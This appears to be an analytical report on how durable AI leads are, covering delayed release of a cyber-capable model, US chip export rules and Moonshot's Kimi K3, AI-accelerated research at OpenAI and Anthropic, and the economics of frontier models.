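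The main objection to withholding is that it lets one company decide who gets protection. Anthropic's 13 partners in the paper were large American companies, and only one was a bank. Smaller organizations benefited when the partners repaired software that both used, but the smaller organizations could not have the model check their own systems. Other companies also benefited indirectly, because independent researchers who had earned rewards for finding flaws in the partners' code moved on to other companies' software.

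Safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers. When Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the leading American models refused to help, so it used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai makes a similar case for what it calls an "open shield". It offers to scan open-source projects for flaws and says its models have found more than 2,400.

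Both sides can cite "Black October", the wave of serious flaws that became public in October 2026, because a rise in disclosures can mean either that attackers are gaining ground or that defenders are finding flaws that already existed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. He also thinks that more people and money are now going into repairs.

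The evidence supports withholding a model for some months better than it supports restricting it permanently. Before August, keeping Mythos Preview from the public probably kept a rare ability from many attackers. Once GLM-5.3 was free to download, a small hospital without access to Mythos was at a disadvantage against attackers who had a model nearly as good at building exploits. The same argument recurs with each more capable model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

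For a few months, Anthropic was in much the same position as Alder, the imaginary company that could find the security flaws in every bank's software. It gave up most of that power by helping its partners fix the flaws. A government agency with the same model and the same head start could have kept the flaws secret and used them to get into other countries' systems. The agency might still have had that access when GLM-5.3 came out.

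## Moonshot and the American chip controls

Anthropic protected its lead for a few months by withholding Mythos Preview. The American government hopes to protect the country's lead for much longer by controlling chips, which limit both the models a company can train and the number of copies it can run. Unlike model weights, chips cannot be downloaded. The Beijing company Moonshot is a useful test of whether the law can maintain a gap in access to chips. It trains its models on rented computers, preferably outside China, and in July 2026 it released one of the best open-weight models in the world. Four months later, the Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals.

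### The rules since 2022

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls in October 2022. Exporters now needed a license to send China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. One criterion was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower connections. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS responded in October 2023 by replacing the connection speed criterion with performance density, which is computing performance relative to the chip's area. BIS also extended the license requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through them.

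The 2023 rules also covered chips sent to other countries for companies with headquarters in China. They were unclear about whether this included chips that a Chinese company rented from a foreign data center. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its controls did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

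In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2025, it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China. In January 2026, it began reviewing license applications for chips such as the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

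The US then tightened its policy again. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also needed licenses, and had needed them since 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). The rule on remote access followed on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts providing that much computing power to such a company.

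The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its score is about 16,000 and the limit is about 750 H100s. Data centers that share a workload count as one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary, and that a supplier must assume the worst if a data center refuses to give information about its customers.

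The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that report on them. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Some data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will decide case by case.

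### Ways round the rules

Renting chips was probably the most important way around the controls, because for years it appeared to be legal. In January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says that renting these chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

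Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without the required licenses.

Smugglers took chips into China itself. Mint reported that banned chips worth $1 billion entered the country between April and July 2025. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips. This is a small fraction of what the leading American developers have, but enough for a large training run.

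Chinese chips were the least successful substitute for American chips in training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek, encouraged by government officials, tried to train its next model on Huawei chips but failed and had to delay the release. By then, Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's best in some respects, but Huawei made fewer chips than Nvidia.

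### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, which Moonshot had released a year earlier. Like DeepSeek's V3-Base, it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, 104 billion according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

On general tests, K3 came close to the best American models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its index. That placed it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 13 points above K2.6, its predecessor from April. (K3.1 Pro's score of 47 in November comes from a later version of the index with harder tests.) Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that users of the comparison website Arena preferred K3 to both American models for building web pages.

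K3 was much weaker at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never built an exploit that took full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

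The measured lag therefore depends on the test, as it did for earlier open-weight models. The blogger scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 scored 155.5 on a preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The estimates differ partly because the Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent and coding tasks, which are K3's strengths. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included no serious mathematics tests, and K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath.

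In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert guessed that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. K3 seems to be about five months behind, which would be a good result for a Chinese model but not unprecedented.

K3 shows that the controls in force until then did not stop a Chinese company from staying within half a year of the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that chip controls cannot work at all, because Moonshot could still rent the chips it could not buy.

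### What the November rule could cost Moonshot

The new limit is tight for Moonshot. An H100 can do about 10^15 of the 16-bit operations commonly used in training each second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s could do the 4 × 10^24 operations that Anson Ho estimated for R1 in about five months. Moonshot's current models need much more computation. If it trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3-Base, the pretraining took roughly 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which would take 750 H100s two years.

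Moonshot could try to rent just under the limit in each of several data centers. This would not help much with pretraining, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and data centers connected for that purpose would count as one.

Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia, according to a report by The Information summarized in Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* (2026) gives a retail price of $2.60 an hour for the slightly older GB200. At that price, $150 million would rent about 6,600 chips for a year.

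The Business Times quotes a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who says the company usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The next major model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027. The same person says the computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

If each major release comes out five months behind the frontier and releases are six months apart, the lag grows to 11 months just before the next release and averages eight. If releases are 12 months apart, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, would reduce these figures. But K4 might be more than five months behind when it comes out, which would increase them.

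The forecast comes from one unnamed person and describes the worst case. BIS may grant some licenses, and Moonshot has been looking for more computing power in Europe, although the rule applies there too. American companies have also slowed Moonshot down by making distillation harder. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the obstacles to distillation to affect smaller updates first, and the loss of rented chips to mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind major releases.

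### Why free weights do not give everyone equal power

Anyone can download K3, but the cognitive power they get from it also depends on how many copies they can run. Moonshot stored most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters at about 4 bits each and the rest more precisely. The file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. Holding one copy in memory would take 49 RTX 5090 gaming cards, with 32 gigabytes each, or 20 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each.

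The chips also need memory to hold what the model has read and written so far in each user's session. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, notes that K3 barely fits in a server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so it is not possible to calculate how many chips it used, but one can estimate what 10,000 agents would need if they all ran on K3.

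The estimate depends on how many agents each chip can serve. The cloud company CoreWeave tested K3 on long tasks with many steps, using 16 chips at a time. GB200 chips worked well with up to 16 simultaneous users, and GB300 chips with up to 32, the most CoreWeave tried. The table is based on the assumption that one agent is as demanding as one of these users. Nvidia sells both chips in racks of 72. Each rack costs $4 million to $6 million, according to *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026).

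| | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1 | 2 |
| Chips for 10,000 agents | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Racks | 139 | 70 |
| Cost of the racks | $560–830 million | $280–420 million |

These numbers could easily be several times too high. Better software might let each chip serve more agents, and agents that spend time waiting for other programs to finish can share a chip. If each chip could serve eight agents, 1,250 chips would be enough.

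Renting is far cheaper than buying for a short project. At SemiAnalysis' prices of $1.86 to $2.60 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 GB200 chips for 88 hours would cost between $1.6 million and $2.3 million. Many companies and almost any government could afford that. It would be harder to find someone who has 10,000 chips free at the same time and is willing and allowed to rent them out.

The November rule makes this much harder for a Chinese company. A GB200 scores about 40,000 under the BIS formula, so a data center can provide a Chinese company with at most 300 of them without a license. At one agent per chip, 300 agents would need about four months to work as many total hours as 10,000 agents do in 88 hours. OpenAI could run 10,000 copies of K3 on about 1.5% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025.

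The advantage is greatest for work that many agents can share, such as searching software for flaws or trying many approaches to a proof. It is smaller when each step depends on the one before, and adding copies doesn't help if none of them can do the task.

The shortage has also affected Moonshot's everyday service. A few days after releasing K2 in July 2025, the company admitted to users that the model was extremely slow. K3's weights are free to download, so an American cloud company can run many more copies of the model than Moonshot can.

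A small user needs far less. A hospital that wants 16 agents could rent 16 GB200 chips for $30 to $42 an hour. The hospital would still depend on whoever owns the chips, but not on Moonshot.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself.

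The total American share must be higher than 71%, because other American companies own chips too. The most recent direct comparison of countries is still the one Segal cites from May 2025, which puts China at 15%. It counts chips by location, so China's share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had access to about 6 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips, or roughly 40% of the world total. Cloud companies use much of the rest for other customers, and could in principle give more of it to a favoured developer.

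The American developers' capacity is also growing fast. Epoch AI reports forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic that imply roughly a fourfold increase in 2026. At that rate, if a Chinese developer added no chips, its capacity relative to theirs would fall to about a quarter of its former level within a year.

### A barrier or a delay

Moonshot's dependence on foreign chips and suppliers' quick response to the new rule are the best evidence that the controls are a lasting barrier. Moonshot's deal was cancelled, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Business Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing power for training. If the industry cannot catch up with Nvidia,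 the gap in chips will widen every year, and Chinese developers will have smaller models and run fewer copies of them.

The opposing view is that the controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. Some evidence already supports this. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which it had less reason to do while it could rent Nvidia's. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend chips. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to be the most exposed to the controls because they rely more on overseas data centers. He calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

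Chinese developers are also getting more out of each chip. Moonshot says K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of training compute as K2's. Z.ai says GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. But Moonshot published a detailed report on K3, so the American developers can use its methods too.

The two views are mostly about different periods. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term and China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. This seems the most likely outcome, but nobody knows how long the near term will last. DeepSeek's failed training run in 2025 suggests that the change to Chinese chips takes years. Even a two-year delay could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up during it.

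The law itself may not last that long. American policy on chips for China has changed direction at least twice since the start of 2025. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has clear authority over computing services, since the bureau earlier supported a bill to give it that authority. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

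Enforcement has been slow as well. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed H800 sales and three more to address renting clearly, and Moonshot built K3 in the meantime. But a large data center is much harder to hide than a smuggled box of chips, and an owner who breaks the rules can lose access to Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Closing the rental market also has a drawback. While Moonshot rents Nvidia chips abroad, the American government can threaten to cut it off. That threat becomes much weaker once Moonshot has moved its training to Huawei chips in China.

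## AI that does AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

People who argue that a lead could become permanent most often cite AI that does AI research, which would speed up the leader, whereas chip controls slow the follower. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published a good deal of evidence that AI is speeding up their research, but that evidence doesn't settle whether this lengthens their lead.

### The software feedback loop

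Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument in their 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They focus on software, meaning the methods and data behind a model, because better software doesn't require new chip factories. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to building and testing new models.
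2. A company with such a system can run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers, so progress speeds up at once.
3. Better software then enlarges the workforce. If a new method halves the computing needed to run one automated researcher, the same chips can run two.
4. Research also gets harder over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first.
5. If the third step outweighs the fourth, each improvement comes sooner than the last, even if the company never buys another chip.

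Whether it does depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce is also twice as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, which is less time whenever r is greater than 1. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

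| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to what software can get out of a chip, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

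Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing, in several areas of computing, how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that r was probably above 1. But the researchers also had more and better chips every year, which may account for some of the progress.

### The compute objection

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If a company multiplies its researchers by a hundred and keeps the same chips, each researcher can run only a hundredth as many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to express this:

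software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the labour makes progress only 46% faster, and quadrupling the pace takes about 12 times the labour. Under the same formula, if only the labour grows, progress in Eth and Davidson's feedback loop keeps accelerating only if r is above 1.8, rather than 1. At r = 2, each doubling would take 97% as long as the previous one, instead of 71%.

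Eth and Davidson discuss this objection and a related one, that training each new generation of models can take months no matter how many researchers there are. They reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. If the number of experiments doubles along with the number of researchers, the original condition applies again. This reply works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for methods that show their value only at large scale, since companies keep making their largest models larger.

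The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, he calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and superhuman AI in fields such as mathematics where a program can check the answers. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

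### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

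Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of assignments to launch them. They successfully answered 72% of technical questions but completed only 29% of assignments to build the environments in which models are trained and tested, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Their success rate was lowest, at 25%, for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run saves people time, but building better training environments does more to improve the next model, so the 46% average probably overstates how much of the important work agents can do.

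Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher's use was just over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August. By October it was $2,400. The agents were then doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was at least 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people gets as much done as a full team without agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up software progress by about a third if compute stayed the same.

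Progress in the models themselves has sped up less so far. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, and part of the difference may come from the different methods and dates. However, OpenAI's researchers used agents very little for most of that period, so the speedup in recent months could be larger than the average.

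People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. They said they worked out some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

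### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to infer from the same increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

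Claude is best at research when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

Anthropic's test of judgement had a more mixed result. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions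 only about 20% of the time. The models can therefore often correct a mistake, but they are not yet as good as a researcher who is on the right track.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether any of this makes the models improve faster. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the study's main result, that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include those of models that Anthropic had not released.

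The size of the speedup is less certain than that interval suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, partly because it was confident that Anthropic had not started increasing its training compute faster. Tadepalli objects that the compute used for experiments also matters. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips, and the extra chips account for some of the progress. After correcting for this, he puts AI's share at less than half.

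The staff's own estimates were much higher. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labour would make software progress almost four times as fast, even with no more compute. METR measured roughly a doubling, which would need only 3.5 times the labour. This suggests that the staff overestimate how much AI helps, though the comparison is rough because METR's figure covers a whole year and the staff were describing their newest model.

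Anthropic has said that code review is one bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the whole job would go only five times faster. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

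### What the agents still do badly

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings.

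A research institute's work is different from training models. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A group led from Princeton University gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

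The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished hours early, with more than half of their budget for AI services unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

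These results are consistent with METR's, because an agent that can't choose a good research question can still double the pace of a researcher who can, if that researcher used to spend most of their time writing code and running tests. But the results suggest that full automation, the first step in Eth and Davidson's argument, has not happened yet. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

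### Six months that span two years of progress

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower and both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index. In January, the leader's automated researchers become good enough to quadruple its pace to 56 points a year. The follower builds an equally good system six months later. The table sets the follower's score that January at 0.

| | January | July | Next January |
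|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 7 | 35 | 63 |
| Follower's score | 0 | 7 | 35 |
| Gap in points | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The follower still reaches each level exactly six months after the leader, but the gap in capability has quadrupled to 28 points, which would have taken two years to gain at the old pace. If the leader's earlier advantage was a somewhat better chatbot, its new one might be a model that can break into most networks alone, while the follower's can only help with hacking.

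If the pace of progress keeps rising, as in the intelligence explosion Eth and Davidson describe, the gap in points keeps growing while the lag stays at six months. The gap shrinks back to 7 points if progress later slows to its old pace. Automated research could therefore give a leader much greater power for a time without making its lead last longer.

### What would make the lag itself grow

The lag grows only if the follower passes through each level of capability more slowly than the leader did. Suppose the follower's automated researchers only triple its pace, to 42 points a year. From July on, the follower gains in a year what the leader gained in nine months, so the lag grows by three months every year.

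A shortage of chips is the most likely reason for this. By Greenblatt's formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute but just as many good human researchers makes its own discoveries at about 35% of the leader's pace. Once AI does all the research, labour depends on chips too. The follower then has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the experiments, and its pace falls to 10% of the leader's, even with an equally good model. It can make up some of the difference by copying, as DeepSeek did with R1, but the difference is larger than before.

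The cost of running agents also favors the leaders. A company whose 500 researchers each used $2,400 of AI a day would spend about $440 million a year at list prices, roughly three times what Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax's entire research compute. OpenAI pays less than list price to use its own models, but a follower would pay list price to rent them.

Secrecy could also slow the follower. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said an uncut METR report could give others "a roadmap". Automated researchers don't leave for a rival or talk to friends at other companies, though the people who supervise them still can.

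The size of the lead also depends on when the leader starts selling its agents. In the example above, suppose the leader starts selling its automated researchers in April and they work just as well for the follower. The follower then speeds up three months earlier, and by July the lag has fallen from six months to less than four. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were the only people who could use Mythos Preview for general work. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* predicts that such early access will become an important advantage, and reports that some engineers at Google DeepMind threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude for Google's own tools.

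There is little sign so far that automated research has lengthened the lag. Anthropic's speedup began around October 2025, yet a year later its best public model and OpenAI's were roughly level on Epoch's index, as one would expect if both companies have similar systems. Chinese developers were still about half a year behind. If their lag grows to nine months, as some expect, the chip rules and the obstacles to distillation could explain the increase without automated research. The two leaders also pulled away from Meta and other rivals before AI could do much research, because early success brought them money, customers and talented staff.

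### Closed and cooperating laboratories

The example treats the leader's pace as given. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what determines it, and what happens when several laboratories learn from one another. His central quantity is a ratio:

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Some of that benefit is lost in review, testing and training, and χ is the fraction that reaches the next model. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed code, for instance, lowers χ. σ is how quickly research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

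In the basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress without changing R. AI can make research much faster while R stays below 1. Fast progress, including a doubling of the kind METR found, therefore doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. The loop can also stop by itself. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again as the remaining improvements get harder to find.

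An improvement at one laboratory can also help others. Suppose that a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If each laboratory worked alone, its gains would fade. But if both improve by 1, each then gains 1.1, with 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, so each round of gains is larger than the last.

Burtsev compares three arrangements. For each, the table shows when the first laboratory reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence in most kinds of intellectual work, and how much longer it takes to reach superintelligence.

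| | Research effort | Delay before gains feed back (years) | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The closed laboratories share little. The leader starts with R at 1 and the other two start below 1, so the gaps between them slowly widen. In the open ecosystem, R is below 1 for each of the three laboratories, but they share so much that it is above 1 for the group. The first open laboratory to reach superintelligence does so four years before the closed leader, with less research effort. On these assumptions, secrecy preserves the leader's advantage over its rivals but slows its own progress.

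Most of the inputs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the basic rate of research to fit surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and considers a delay of half a year plausible for a single developer. He had no direct estimates of a, of how fast research gets harder, or of how quickly χ rises. He also assumed the positions of AGI and superintelligence on his scale and all the figures for effort, delay and sharing in the three arrangements. The open ecosystem does well largely because he assumed that its laboratories learn a great deal from one another.

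The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure. To tell whether a leader's research is self-reinforcing, researchers would need to know how much each improvement speeds up later research, how much of that benefit reaches the leader's next model, and how quickly new improvements are getting harder to find. With several laboratories, they would also need to know how much each learns from the others. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

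## The market for frontier models: whether sales pay for the next lead

Frontier research is expensive whether people or AI agents do it, so a lead lasts longer if it earns enough to pay for the next one. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, describe the cycle developers hope for, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Whether this cycle favours one company, several or none depends on how much a developer can earn from a model before rivals match it.

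### Why the market might tip to one company

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the large fixed cost of training and the low cost of each answer favour companies with many customers. A developer also gains by serving many industries, because one model can correct code, edit text and plan holidays. Adapting that model to a particular use, such as medicine, adds a smaller fixed cost, whereas ten specialized companies would each have to pay for pretraining.

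Rising fixed costs reduce the number of companies a market can support. Suppose customers pay AI developers $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. At most six developers can cover their costs. If the cost per developer triples and the $60 billion only doubles, the number falls to four. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

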